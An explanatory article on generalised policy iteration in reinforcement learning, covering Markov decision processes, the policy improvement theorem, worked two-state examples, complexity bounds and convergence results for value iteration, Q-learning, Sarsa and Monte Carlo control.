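# Generalised policy iteration: its guarantees, and how policy-gradient and RLHF training depart from them

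## What is generalised policy iteration?

Generalised policy iteration (GPI) is a pattern that most reinforcement learning algorithms share. In this branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward, a number it receives after each action. In GPI, one process estimates how good the program's current way of acting is, while another changes that way of acting to do better by the estimate. Sutton and Barto introduced the term in the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, and claimed that almost all reinforcement learning methods fit the pattern.

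Some algorithms of this kind provably end at the best possible way of acting. Others, including the methods that fine-tune language models on human ratings, follow only parts of the pattern, so the proofs apply to them only in part or not at all.

### States, rewards and values

The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions for each state, and a probability p(s′, r | s, a) that action a in state s leads to the next state s′ and the reward r. A state might be a position in backgammon or the charge left in a robot's battery. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state must contain everything about the past that matters for the future.

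An MDP with two states is enough to show how generalised policy iteration works. In state A, the action "stay" gives a reward of 1 and keeps the agent (the program that acts) in A, while "move" gives a reward of 0 and leads to B. In B, "stay" gives a reward of 2 and keeps the agent in B, while "return" gives a reward of 0 and leads back to A. Nothing in this MDP is random, and it never ends.

The agent's goal is a large total of reward over the long run, which may mean accepting less at the next step. The name for that total is the return:

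G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

R₁ is the next reward, R₂ is the one after it, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, the tenth reward counts about 39% as much as the first. A reward of 1 at every step forever gives a return of 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, and a reward of 2 at every step gives 20. Without the discount, both sums would be infinite, so we couldn't compare them. γ can be 1 in tasks that end, such as games.

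The theory of GPI concerns only expected return. A way of acting is optimal if it maximises the expected return under whatever reward the designer chose, even if that reward is a poor description of what people wanted. For example, a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces could learn to capture pieces and lose the game, and the convergence proofs would still hold.

A policy, written π(a | s), is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Once the policy is fixed, so is the expected return from every state. The value function records it, in one version for states and another for pairs of a state and an action:

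v(s) = the expected value of G, starting in s and following π

q(s, a) = the expected value of G, starting in s, taking action a, and following π afterwards

Every v and every q belongs to some particular policy, which is easy to forget because the notation often leaves the policy out. The difference between them is the advantage:

advantage of a in s = q(s, a) − v(s)

The advantage measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. Since v(s) is the average of q(s, a) over the policy's choices, an action that the policy always takes in that state has an advantage of zero.

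Computing v from the definition would mean adding up infinitely many rewards. The Bellman equation avoids this. The return from now on equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the next step on, and so the values of neighbouring states have to fit together:

v(s) = Σ π(a | s) p(s′, r | s, a) [r + γ v(s′)]

The sum is over all actions a, next states s′ and rewards r. The value of a state is the expected next reward plus the expected discounted value of the next state. Each state has one equation and one unknown, and when γ is below 1 the equations have exactly one solution.

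When the probabilities p are known, we can therefore find v by solving linear equations. For large problems, it is more practical to start with any guess for v, substitute it into the right-hand side of the equations to get a better guess, and repeat. One such pass over all the states is called a sweep.

### Evaluation and improvement

Policy evaluation makes the value function consistent with the current policy. Policy improvement, in its classical form, makes the policy greedy: in each state it puts all the probability on actions with the highest estimated value. Sutton and Barto use the term generalised policy iteration (GPI) for the general idea of letting these two interact, "independent of the granularity and other details of the two processes". Evaluation may run to completion before the policy changes, or the two may alternate state by state.

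The improvement need not go all the way either. Any change that raises the policy's expected value under the current estimates moves in the same direction. The general word for such a change is greedification, and the fully greedy policy is its extreme case. (Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the numerical parameters of a policy directly, work by small changes.)

Sutton and Barto describe the two processes as both competing and cooperating. Changing the policy typically makes the value function wrong, because its values described the old policy. Correcting the values typically means the policy is no longer greedy, because some other action now has the highest value.

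There is only one kind of place where both can come to rest. The value function stops changing only when it is correct for the current policy, and the policy stops changing only when it is greedy with respect to that value function. If both hold at once, then v satisfies a second equation, the Bellman optimality equation, in which a maximum replaces the average over the policy's choices:

v(s) = max over a of Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [r + γ v(s′)]

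When γ is below 1, the only function that solves this equation is the value function of an optimal policy. So a policy that is greedy with respect to its own value function is optimal, and the search can stop.

This argument identifies the resting point but does not show that a given algorithm reaches it. Sutton and Barto offer a picture in which correct values form one line and greedy policies another, with the optimum where the lines cross. A full evaluation jumps to the first line, a full improvement jumps to the second, and alternating between them produces a zigzag that closes in on the crossing. They add that the real geometry is much more complicated. The picture is a good memory aid, but convergence has to be proved separately.

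### The two-state example, worked through

With γ = 0.9, we start with a poor policy that stays in A and returns from B to A. The Bellman equations are v(A) = 1 + 0.9 v(A) and v(B) = 0 + 0.9 v(A), which give v(A) = 10 and v(B) = 9. The table shows the state values and the resulting action values for this policy and the next two.

| Policy | v(A) | v(B) | q(A, stay) | q(A, move) | q(B, stay) | q(B, return) |
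|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A, return from B | 10 | 9 | 10 | 8.1 | 10.1 | 9 |
| Stay in A, stay in B | 10 | 20 | 10 | 18 | 20 | 9 |
| Move from A, stay in B | 18 | 20 | 17.2 | 18 | 20 | 16.2 |

Staying in B once and then following the starting policy is worth 2 + 0.9 × 9 = 10.1, more than the 9 from "return", so the greedy policy switches to "stay" in B. It keeps the same action in A, because moving is worth only 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.

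After the switch, the old value of 9 for B is wrong. Re-evaluating gives v(B) = 2 + 0.9 v(B), so v(B) = 20 and the values become (10, 20). Now "stay" in A is no longer greedy, because moving is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18 and staying is worth 10. The policy switches again, evaluation gives (18, 20), and in the last row of the table no alternative action beats the one that the policy takes. Neither evaluation nor improvement changes anything further, so this policy is optimal. The procedure visited three of the four deterministic policies; the fourth moves back and forth between A and B and earns no reward.

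The value of "move" in A rises from 8.1 to 18 although nothing in the environment has changed. Moving to B was a bad choice only because the old policy would then have moved straight back to A. An action value is the expected return from taking an action and then following a particular policy, so it can become out of date when the policy changes. The algorithm therefore has to evaluate again after it improves the policy.

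In B, "stay" had an advantage of only 1.1 under the starting policy, but adopting it raised the value of B by 11. The advantage counts the gain from departing from the old policy once. The new policy makes the same departure at every step, so the total gain is 1.1 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 11. By the policy improvement theorem, greedy changes based on correct values never make a policy worse in any finite MDP with discounting.

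### Where the classical algorithms fit

Two questions are enough to place the best-known algorithms. How much evaluation takes place before the policy improves? And how greedy is the improvement?

Policy iteration, the algorithm in the worked example, carries out both evaluation and improvement as far as possible. It evaluates each policy completely and then switches to a fully greedy one.

Value iteration also improves the policy greedily, but does only one sweep of evaluation before each improvement. The two steps merge into a single update, which replaces v(s) with the right-hand side of the Bellman optimality equation. Starting from (0, 0) in the two-state example, the first three sweeps give (1, 2), (1.9, 3.8) and (3.42, 5.42). The greedy policy can become optimal long before the values are accurate. Here it is optimal after two sweeps, when the estimate for B is 3.8 and the true value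 is 20. That estimate takes 44 sweeps to come within one per cent of 20.

Some algorithms fall between these two and make several sweeps per improvement. Others update single states in any convenient order instead of making sweeps. Full sweeps are impractical in large problems. Sutton and Barto put the number of states in backgammon above 10²⁰, and a computer that updated a million of them each second would need about three million years for one sweep. Versions that improve the policy before its evaluation is complete are usually called optimistic policy iteration.

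All these methods need the probabilities p. Monte Carlo control does without them and learns from experience. The agent plays an episode, meaning one run of the task from start to finish, and the algorithm averages the returns that followed each action in each state. Then it improves the policy in the states that the agent visited. So there is one episode of evaluation per improvement, at least in the common version. (The two-state example never ends, so Monte Carlo control could handle it only with an artificial cut-off.)

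When the algorithm learns from experience, it has to estimate q rather than v, because knowing that B is worth 20 does not help an agent that does not know which action leads to B. It also has to keep trying every action. A fully greedy policy would never again try an action that happened to do badly at first, so the estimate for that action would never improve. One remedy is to start episodes in randomly chosen state-action pairs. A more practical one is an ε-greedy policy, which usually takes the best-looking action but with a small probability ε picks an action at random. If ε stays fixed, however, the method can do no better than the best policy that keeps this much randomness.

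Sarsa cuts evaluation down to a single step of experience. Write Q for the estimate of q, and suppose that the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r, lands in s′ and there chooses a′. Sarsa, whose name spells out this sequence of state, action, reward, state and action, makes the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where the step size α sets how far the estimate moves. The policy is typically ε-greedy with respect to Q, so it shifts as soon as Q does.

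Q-learning also updates after each step, but it replaces Q(s′, a′) with the highest Q available in s′. Suppose the agent moves from A to B with the estimates in the first row of the table, and its next action is "return". Sarsa then shifts its estimate for "move" towards 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Q-learning shifts it towards 0.9 × 10.1 = 9.09, whatever the agent does next. Q-learning therefore evaluates a fully greedy policy, while the policy that gathers the experience still explores.

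Sutton and Barto show how this difference can affect behaviour on a small grid where each step gives a reward of −1, and stepping off a cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. Both algorithms explore with ε = 0.1. Q-learning learns the values of the shortest path, which runs along the edge, and its agent sometimes falls off because of random actions. Sarsa takes those random actions into account and settles on a longer path away from the edge. Sarsa therefore collects more reward during training, even though Q-learning has learned the values of the better policy. If ε were gradually reduced to zero, both would end up on the short path.

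### Origins of the term

Most of these algorithms predate the term "generalised policy iteration". In the 1950s, Richard Bellman developed dynamic programming, the family of methods that compute optimal policies from a known model. He published the Bellman equation in 1957. Ronald Howard set out policy iteration in 1960. He had devised it to decide how the retailer Sears should mail its catalogues, a problem on which he had previously used value iteration. In 1989, Chris Watkins introduced Q-learning, which learns from experience, and explicitly tied it to dynamic programming.

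The term "generalized policy iteration" appears in the first edition of Sutton and Barto's book (1998), and the second edition (2018) defines it in almost the same way. The term gave readers a way to see Howard's, Bellman's and Watkins's algorithms as variations on one scheme.

### A description of many algorithms

GPI is a general scheme rather than a single algorithm. It leaves open how much evaluation to do, how greedy to be, how to store the values and where the data come from. A convergence proof has to specify all of these, so the guarantees are for particular algorithms, such as policy iteration, value iteration and, under certain conditions, Q-learning, rather than for GPI as a whole. Sutton and Barto write that convergence has been proved in some cases, most notably for the classical dynamic programming methods, and that in others the idea of GPI improves understanding even without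 a proof.

The terms "policy", "value" and "improvement" apply both to a table with two rows and to a neural network with billions of parameters, which makes it easy to assume that convergence results for tables also hold for neural networks. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026), a recent textbook covering topics from MDPs to language models, lists this assumption as a practical pitfall.

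## Why does greedy improvement reach an optimal policy when values are exact?

When the values are exact, repeated greedy steps, made in every state at once, lead to better policies and eventually to an optimal one. This is not obvious, because each step looks only one action ahead and uses the values of the policy it replaces, but the proof is short.

### The policy improvement theorem

Let v and q be the values of the old policy π, and let v′ be the state values of a new policy π′. Suppose that in every state s

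Σ π′(a | s) q(s, a) ≥ v(s)

where the sum is over actions. The left-hand side is the value of following π′ for one step and π from then on. So the assumption is that a single step of the new policy does no harm, wherever the agent takes it. By the policy improvement theorem, following π′ for ever does no harm either: v′(s) ≥ v(s) in every state, and v′(s) > v(s) wherever the assumed inequality is strict.

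The proof in Sutton and Barto's chapter *Dynamic Programming* applies the inequality one step at a time. Let wₙ(s) be the expected return of an agent that starts in s, follows π′ for n steps and then follows π. Then w₀(s) is v(s), and w₁(s) is the left-hand side of the inequality above, so w₁ ≥ w₀ in every state.

Now compare an agent that follows π′ for n + 1 steps with one that follows it for n steps. They behave identically for the first n steps, so they have the same chance of being in any given state Sₙ at that point. From there, one agent takes another step of π′ before going back to π, and the other goes back at once. The difference between them is

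wₙ₊₁(s) − wₙ(s) = γⁿ × the expected value of [w₁(Sₙ) − v(Sₙ)]

The bracket is never negative, whatever state Sₙ turns out to be. Therefore

v(s) = w₀(s) ≤ w₁(s) ≤ w₂(s) ≤ …

As n grows, wₙ(s) approaches v′(s), because the two differ only in rewards that come after step n, and the factor γⁿ shrinks those towards zero. So v′(s) ≥ v(s). If the original inequality is strict at s, the first inequality in the chain is also strict, so v′(s) > v(s).

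The differences between neighbouring terms also add up to the total improvement, such as the gain of 11 in the two-state example.

The assumption has to hold in every state because the new policy may lead the agent to any state, including ones the old policy rarely visited. A gain of 1 in the starting state helps little if the new policy makes a worse choice in the next state.

The theorem does not specify the size of the improvement. Sutton and Barto give an example on a 4 × 4 grid, where every move earns a reward of −1 until the agent reaches one of two corners. From any other square, an agent that moves at random needs at least 14 moves on average. A policy greedy with respect to the random policy's values needs at most three moves and is already optimal.

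### Why the search stops, and why it stops at an optimum

A greedy policy always meets the theorem's assumption, since the highest value of q in a state is at least the current policy's average there. So each round of policy iteration gives a policy at least as good as the last, and a strictly better one if any action in any state had a positive advantage.

If no such action is left, π is greedy for its own values. The Bellman optimality equation already implied that such a policy is optimal, and the theorem's proof gives a more direct reason. In each state s, any other policy's average of q is at most the maximum, which is now v(s), so following that policy for one step and then π is no better than following π throughout. By the same proof with the inequalities reversed, following the other policy for two steps is no better than following it for one, and so on. The other policy is therefore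 no better than π in any state.

*The Smoothed Complexity of Policy Iteration for Markov Decision Processes* (Christ and Yannakakis, 2022) points out that policy iteration is a local search that cannot get stuck at a suboptimal policy. It checks only changes to the action in a single state, but a policy that no such change can improve is optimal. In many other problems, local search can get stuck at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

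*Exponential Lower Bounds For Policy Iteration* (Fearnley, 2010) gives the standard argument that policy iteration terminates. Each iteration raises the value of at least one state and lowers none, so the algorithm can never return to an earlier policy, since that would require some value to fall. With n states and k actions in each, there are only kⁿ deterministic policies, so the algorithm must eventually stop, and it can stop only at a policy with no improvement left.

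If two actions are equally good, an algorithm that breaks ties arbitrarily may alternate forever between two equally good policies. Sutton and Barto's pseudocode has this bug, and they leave the fix as an exercise. Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, avoid it by keeping the old action whenever it is still among the best.

The algorithm can switch any non-empty set of improvable states to their greedy actions, leave the rest alone, and still get a strictly better policy. Scherrer (2013) states the theorem in this form in *Improved and Generalized Upper Bounds on the Complexity of Policy Iteration*. The choice of states affects only how long the search takes.

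The whole argument rests on five conditions:

- The problem is a finite MDP. Finiteness limits the number of policies, and the Markov property allows the proof to compare two agents by the state they are in, whatever happened before.
- The algorithm has the exact values of the current policy in all states. If it overestimates a poor action, a greedy switch can make the policy worse.
- Whenever some state has an action with a positive advantage, the algorithm switches at least one such state, and it never switches to an action with a negative advantage.
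- Either γ is below 1, or every policy that the algorithm considers is certain to finish the task. Otherwise, the rewards after step n need not fade away, and the values may be infinite.
- Every policy in the sequence is deterministic.

None of these conditions requires the reward to describe what people want.

### Steady improvement can stall

Many modern algorithms don't meet the last condition because they use stochastic policies, which spread probability over several actions. There are infinitely many stochastic policies, so a sequence of them can keep improving forever.

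In *Value Improved Actor Critic Algorithms*, Oren, van der Vaart and colleagues (2024) define a policy improvement operator as a procedure that turns any non-optimal policy into one that is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. They prove, in a theorem titled "Improvement is not enough", that policy iteration with such an operator can fail to reach an optimal policy even when every evaluation is exact.

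A problem with one state and two actions is enough to see why. The better action gives a reward of 1, the other gives 0, and then the episode ends. If p is the probability of the better action, the value of the policy is also p, and the optimal policy has p = 1. Let the operator work as follows:

- If p is below 0.75, it moves p halfway to 0.75.
- If p is 0.75 or more, it moves p halfway to 1.

For every p below 1, the new p is higher, so this is a policy improvement operator. Starting from p = 0.5, it produces 0.625, 0.6875 and 0.71875. After n steps, p = 0.75 − 0.25 / 2ⁿ, so the policy improves at every step but never reaches 0.75. If it started at p = 0.8, it would approach 1.

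The run from 0.5 never uses the second half of the rule, but the operator needs it to satisfy the definition. Without it, the operator would leave p = 0.75 unchanged, and the failure would be obvious. The full rule would improve the policy at p = 0.75, but the sequence only converges to that policy and never reaches it. This is possible only because the rule jumps at 0.75. In this problem, a rule that varied continuously with p and improved every p below 1 could not stall.

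Oren and colleagues' own version uses rewards of 1 and 2 and an operator that mixes the current policy with a softmax policy, which gives actions probabilities proportional to the exponentials of their values. If the two actions start with equal probabilities, the probability of taking the better one gradually rises to about 0.73. They also show that deterministic policies can stall when actions are continuous. If the action is a number between 0 and 1 and the reward equals that number, an operator can keep raising the action without ever passing 0.6.

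### Conditions that rule out stalling

Oren and colleagues focus on greedification operators to find out which operators are safe. Given a policy and a table of action values, such an operator returns a policy whose average value under that table is no lower in any state and higher in at least one, unless the original policy is already greedy. When the table holds the original policy's exact values, the policy improvement theorem guarantees that every greedification operator is a policy improvement operator.

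An operator can improve policies without being a greedification operator. In one example, the three actions in the first state are worth −1, 0 and −2 under the starting policy. The optimal policy takes the third action, because an agent that takes it and then acts well gets a reward of 3. An operator that makes random changes to the whole policy, and keeps any that raise the value of some state without lowering the value of any other, can find this policy in a single step. A greedification operator can't, because it would have to move from an action worth −1 to one worth −2 under the starting policy.

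Their necessary condition is that repeatedly applying the operator with the table of values held fixed must make the policy converge to one that is greedy for that table. The halfway rule above does not meet this condition. The condition is necessary because in some problems, including the example above, every policy has the same action values, so policy iteration just applies the operator repeatedly with a fixed table.

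Always switching to an action that beats the current one isn't sufficient, because in most problems the values change as the policy does. Oren and colleagues describe a state with three actions. The third is worth 3. The other two lead to states where the policy keeps improving by smaller and smaller amounts, so their values keep rising but stay below 1, and they repeatedly overtake each other. In the three-action state, the operator switches to the worst action that still beats the current one. If the values were fixed, it would reach the third action within two steps. Because they change, it switches between the other two each time one overtakes the other, and never reaches the third.

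Either of two stronger conditions prevents this. One, "lower-bounded greedification", requires each table of values to have a positive minimum ε that every application of the operator must gain more than, unless it produces a greedy policy. The gains therefore cannot shrink towards zero as they did under the halfway rule. Operators that produce deterministic policies satisfy this condition when the number of actions is finite, because the gain from switching actions is at least the smallest non-zero difference between two action values.

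The alternative, "limit-sufficient greedification", allows the gains to shrink, but if the tables of values converge, the policies must converge to one that is greedy for the limiting table. The operator in Gumbel MuZero, a planning algorithm that multiplies the probability of each action by an exponential weight, meets this condition as long as every action starts with nonzero probability. The fully greedy operator meets both conditions.

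Oren and colleagues prove that policy iteration converges to an optimal policy for any operator that satisfies either condition, even with only a few sweeps of evaluation between improvements. It reaches an optimal policy after finitely many iterations with lower-bounded greedification, but may converge only in the limit with limit-sufficient greedification.

However, the proof covers only finite-horizon problems, in which every episode ends after a fixed number of steps. It works backwards from the final states, whose values are correct from the start. The policy at the last decision therefore converges, which makes the values one step earlier converge, and so on back to the first decision. A task that goes on for ever, like the two-state example, has no last decision from which to begin. The proof therefore leaves out much of reinforcement learning, which concerns discounted tasks with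 no fixed end.

To prove that an algorithm reaches an optimal policy, its designers therefore have to show both that each update improves the policy and that the improvements don't shrink so quickly that the policy never gets there.

### How many iterations does it take?

The argument above guarantees that policy iteration over deterministic policies ends, but it limits the number of iterations only to the number of policies, which is 10¹⁰⁰ for 100 states with 10 actions each. For n states with k actions each, Mansour and Singh's *On the Complexity of Policy Iteration* lowered the limit for the fully greedy version to the order of kⁿ / n, which is still about 10⁹⁸ in this example. *Improved bound on the worst case complexity of Policy Iteration* (2014) reduced the constant factor, but the limit still grows exponentially with the number of states.

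In practice, policy iteration is far quicker. Sutton and Barto apply it to a car rental firm with two locations, where the manager decides each night how many cars to move between them. The problem has 441 states and more than 10²⁶⁰ deterministic policies. Starting from the policy of never moving a car, it reaches the optimum after four improvements. Scherrer notes that on randomly generated problems, the number of iterations often grows more slowly than the number of states.

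A fixed discount factor explains part of this speed. Ye proved in *The Simplex and Policy-Iteration Methods Are Strongly Polynomial* (2011) that the number of iterations then grows only polynomially with the numbers of states and actions. "Strongly" means that the bound does not depend on the size or precision of the rewards and probabilities. Scherrer later tightened it. With n states, m state-action pairs in total and natural logarithms, policy iteration ends after at most

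(m − n) × ⌈ (1 / (1 − γ)) log(1 / (1 − γ)) ⌉

iterations, where the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. For 100 states, 10 actions in each and γ = 0.9, this is 900 × 24 = 21,600. Ye's original formula gives about 10 million for the same problem.

The bound comes from showing that the algorithm permanently discards bad actions at a steady rate. The loss of an action in a state is the state's optimal value minus the value of taking that action once and acting optimally afterwards. If the largest loss among the current policy's actions is L, the policy loses at most L at each step, so its total shortfall in any state is at most L / (1 − γ), or 10L when γ = 0.9.

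Each iteration multiplies the largest shortfall by at most γ. After 24 iterations, it is at most 0.9²⁴ × 10L, or about 0.8L. A policy that still took the action with loss L would fall short by at least L in that state, so the algorithm must have dropped that action and can never choose it again. The same reasoning then applies to the new policy. Each state has to keep one action, so at most 900 can be discarded, and the algorithm discards at least one every 24 iterations until the policy is optimal.

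The factor 1 / (1 − γ) is only 10 at γ = 0.9 but grows without limit as γ approaches 1. The table shows how much the worst case depends on the setting. "Howard's rule" is the usual version of policy iteration, which switches every improvable state to its best action. "Dantzig's rule" switches only the state with the largest advantage and then evaluates again. It corresponds to a rule in the simplex method for linear programming, and Post and Ye analysed it in *The simplex method is strongly polynomial for deterministic Markov decision processes* (2012). In the table, N is the number of states, and "deterministic" means that each action from a given state always leads to the same next state.

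| Setting | Rule | Iterations in the worst case | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed γ below 1 | Howard's or Dantzig's | Polynomial | Ye; Scherrer |
| No discount (total or average reward), some random transitions | Howard's | Exponential in N | Fearnley |
| No discount, rewards and probabilities open to small changes | Howard's | At least 2 to a power of order N^(1/3) | Christ and Yannakakis |
| Deterministic problem, γ extremely close to 1 | Howard's | Exponential in N | Zhong and Ye |
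| Deterministic problem, any γ below 1 | Dantzig's | Polynomial | Post and Ye |

Fearnley's construction makes policy iteration simulate a binary counter. The problem contains a group of states for each bit, and the policy's choices in that group record whether the bit is 0 or 1. With n bits, the algorithm passes through all 2ⁿ settings before it reaches the optimum.

Greedy improvement is slow here because it ranks actions by their advantage, which measures the gain from taking an action once. In each group, one action has a tiny probability of leading to a very valuable state and otherwise leaves the agent where it is, able to try again. Without a discount, delay doesn't reduce the return, so always taking this action would bring a huge gain, but its advantage is less than 1. Fearnley adds other actions with an advantage of at least 1, and the algorithm works through those first. Higher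 bits have more of these added actions, so the bits change in counting order.

With γ = 0.9, the long wait would make the prize worth almost nothing. Christ and Yannakakis report that Hollanders and colleagues extended the exponential bound to discounted problems in 2012, but only for discount factors exponentially close to 1.

Fearnley's example depends on finely tuned numbers, and Christ and Yannakakis could not make it withstand small changes. They therefore built a different problem, in which policy iteration remains slow after any change of up to 1/N in the rewards and probabilities, as long as the changes add no new transitions. So noise in the numbers does not by itself explain why policy iteration is fast in practice.

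It was long unclear whether deterministic problems were easier, because the known lower bounds for them grew only with the square of the number of states. *Lower Bound on Howard Policy Iteration for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Asadi et al., 2025) constructs examples with this growth. Hansen conjectured in 2012 that the number of iterations never exceeds the number of state-action pairs. Zhong and Ye refuted this in 2026 with deterministic average-reward problems that have at most four actions per state and take exponentially many iterations. In the discounted case, two actions per state are enough. The discount factor in that case differs from 1 by less than 1 / 4^N, which makes 1 / (1 − γ) itself exponential, so the result does not conflict with Ye's theorem.

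On these deterministic problems, Dantzig's rule is exponentially faster than Howard's, although it is less greedy. Howard's rule changes the actions in many states at once, choosing each change using values computed as if the other states' actions stayed the same. Scherrer observes that these simultaneous changes can interfere with one another and leave only a small improvement. Dantzig's rule makes one change at a time and recomputes the values after each.

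Switching one state at a time can still be slow, though. According to *An exponential lower bound for Cunningham's rule* (2013), Melekopoglou and Condon found a problem where always switching the lowest-numbered improvable state takes exponentially many iterations, whatever the discount factor. Dantzig's rule also loses its advantage when transitions are random and there is no discount. Christ and Yannakakis give problems like this where it needs more than polynomially many iterations.

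## Does it still converge when evaluation is cut short or sampled?

Evaluating every policy exactly takes a lot of computation with a known model and is impossible without one, so practical algorithms stop the evaluation early, estimate the values from experience, or do both. Several of these algorithms still provably reach an optimal policy when the values are stored in a table with a separate entry for each state or state-action pair. Monte Carlo control is one of the simplest, but it still has no complete convergence proof after nearly three decades.

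### A few sweeps instead of a full evaluation

If we know the transition probabilities, we can use modified policy iteration, which Martin Puterman and Moon Chirl Shin analysed in 1978. It switches to the greedy policy, makes m sweeps of evaluation starting from the existing values, and repeats. With m = 1 it is value iteration, and as m grows it approaches policy iteration.

Value iteration converges because each sweep is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two tables of values closer together. If the tables differ by at most e in any state, they differ by at most γe after the sweep, because the rewards are the same for both, the next state's value is multiplied by γ, and taking the best action cannot widen the gap. A sweep leaves the optimal values v\* unchanged, so it multiplies the largest error of any other table by at most γ.

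For larger m, the proof needs another step. Write Tv for the result of a value iteration sweep applied to v, and suppose that Tv ≥ v in every state. Further sweeps under the same greedy policy π can then only raise the values, and they approach the true values of π from below. So after m sweeps

Tv ≤ new estimate ≤ values of π ≤ v\*

The new estimate is at least as close to v\* as value iteration's would be, and it again satisfies the starting condition. If the initial values are too high to satisfy the condition, we can imagine subtracting a constant from all of them that is large enough to fix this. The subtraction doesn't change which actions are greedy, and its effect on the values shrinks by a factor of γ with each sweep. Modified policy iteration therefore converges from any starting values.

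In the two-state example, two sweeps from zero were enough to make the greedy policy optimal, because moving from A beats staying once the estimate for B exceeds the estimate for A by more than 1.11, even if both estimates are far from the true values. With m = 5 sweeps per round, the values are about (4.1, 8.2) after the first round and (11.0, 13.0) after the second. Ten sweeps of value iteration give the same final values but compare the actions in every state ten times instead of twice. When each state has hundreds of actions, making only two comparisons per state saves most of the computation.

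### Updating states in any order

Value iteration still converges when it updates single states in any order, as long as every state keeps getting updates. However, some programs store the policy separately from the values, so they can evaluate a state at one time and improve its policy at another. Ronald Williams and Leemon Baird showed in 1993 that such a program can cycle forever.

Four states in a circle are enough to produce a cycle. In each state, "step" gives no reward and leads to the next state, while "jump" gives a reward of 1 and leads to the state opposite. With γ = 0.9, always jumping is optimal and worth 10 everywhere. Suppose that the estimates for states 1 to 4 are 0, 10, 10 and 0, and that the stored action in states 2 and 3 is "step". The program then does the following:

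1. It improves state 1 and evaluates it. Jumping to state 3 looks best, at 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, so the estimate for state 1 rises to 10.
2. It evaluates state 3 under the stored action. Stepping to state 4 is worth 0, so the estimate for state 3 falls to 0.
3. It improves state 1 again. Jumping to state 3 now looks worth 1 and stepping to state 2 looks worth 9, so the stored action becomes "step".

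The estimates are now 10, 10, 0 and 0, which is the original pattern moved one place around the circle, and the stored "step" actions have moved with it. If the program repeats the three operations, each time one place further around, the estimates and actions return to their starting values after four rounds. Every state has then had two evaluations and two improvements. The cycle persists because the program chooses "step" when the next state's estimate is high but evaluates that choice only after the estimate has dropped.

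Williams and Baird also showed that cycling cannot occur if the starting values are low enough that no evaluation update would lower any of them. Later updates then never lower an estimate, and no estimate can exceed its optimal value. Starting every value at zero meets this condition if no reward is negative. Alternatively, the program can choose a state's best action and update its value in a single operation. This is value iteration one state at a time, and it converges from any starting values.

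### Q-learning and Sarsa

Without a model, the algorithm has to learn from sampled rewards and transitions, so every update contains noise. The step size α must shrink for the noise to average out, but if it shrinks too fast, learning stops early. The usual conditions, for each state-action pair, are

Σ α = ∞ and Σ α² < ∞

where the sums run over all updates of that pair. Setting α = 1/n at the n-th update, which produces an ordinary average, meets both. A constant step size fails the second condition, and the estimates keep fluctuating. With α = 1/n², the first condition fails, and the estimates may never get near their targets.

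*Q-Learning and Enhanced Policy Iteration* (Bertsekas and Yu, 2012) describes Q-learning as a sampled version of value iteration. Each update is a noisy version of a sweep's update to one state-action pair, and its target does not depend on what the agent does next, so the contraction argument still applies. Watkins and Dayan proved convergence in 1992, and two papers in 1994 derived the result from the general theory of noisy iterations. With γ below 1, Q-learning converges to the optimal action values with probability 1 if every pair is updated infinitely often and the step sizes meet the two conditions.

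Sarsa's values, unlike Q-learning's, reflect the reward lost to exploration. In the two-state example with ε fixed at 0.1, the best ε-greedy policy has values of about 16.3 in A and 18.2 in B, compared with 18 and 20 for the optimal policy. *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) proved that Sarsa converges to the optimal values if the conditions for Q-learning hold and exploration fades to zero while every action is still tried infinitely often.

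Setting ε = 1/n on the n-th visit to a state achieves this, because the sum of 1/n is infinite, so random choices never stop. With ε = 1/n², the expected number of random choices in a state is only about 1.6 over all of training, so the agent may permanently abandon a good action after a few unlucky tries.

### Why Monte Carlo control is harder

Monte Carlo control with exploring starts explores only by beginning each episode with a random state-action pair. Sutton and Barto call its convergence "one of the most fundamental open theoretical questions in reinforcement learning".

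A one-state example shows the difficulty. The good action gives a reward of 1 and the bad action gives 0. Both lead back to the same state, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

| Current policy | q(good) | q(bad) |
|---|---|---|
| Always good | 10 | 9 |
| Always bad | 1 | 0 |

Each row ranks the actions correctly. But if the bad action's estimate comes from the first row and the good action's from the second, the bad action has the higher estimate, 9 to 1. Monte Carlo averages can mix the rows like this because they contain returns from every policy the algorithm has used. Q-learning avoids the problem because its target doesn't depend on the current policy.

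Oliviers and Vinnicombe (2026) explain in *Convergence of Monte Carlo Optimistic Policy Iteration* why the algorithm can't settle permanently on a suboptimal policy. If it did, the averages would converge to that policy's true values. A suboptimal policy isn't greedy for its own values, so the algorithm would switch away from it. The algorithm can therefore fail only by switching between policies forever.

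How often each estimate changes depends on which parts of an episode the algorithm uses. Initial-visit updates change only the state-action pair that starts the episode. First-visit updates change every pair in the episode, using the return that followed its first appearance. Every-visit updates use the return that followed each appearance, which can bias the estimates, and most of the proofs don't use them.

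### Equal update frequencies

Tsitsiklis (2002), in *On the Convergence of Optimistic Policy Iteration*, proved convergence for γ below 1 when every pair is updated equally often. Winnicki and Srikant (2023), in *On The Convergence Of Policy Iteration-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that his proof resembles the one for modified policy iteration.

The idea is easiest to see with state values and no noise. Suppose that every estimate moves the same fraction α of the way to the true value under the greedy policy π:

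v′ = (1 − α) v + α × (values of π)

A sweep under π turns v into Tv and leaves the values of π unchanged, so it turns this mixture into (1 − α) Tv + α × (values of π). A sweep with the best actions does at least as well, and therefore

Tv′ − v′ ≥ (1 − α)(Tv − v)

The amount by which a sweep would lower any estimate shrinks towards zero. In the limit, Tv ≥ v, the condition used in the proof for modified policy iteration. The argument fails when α differs between states, because a sweep mixes the values of neighbouring states.

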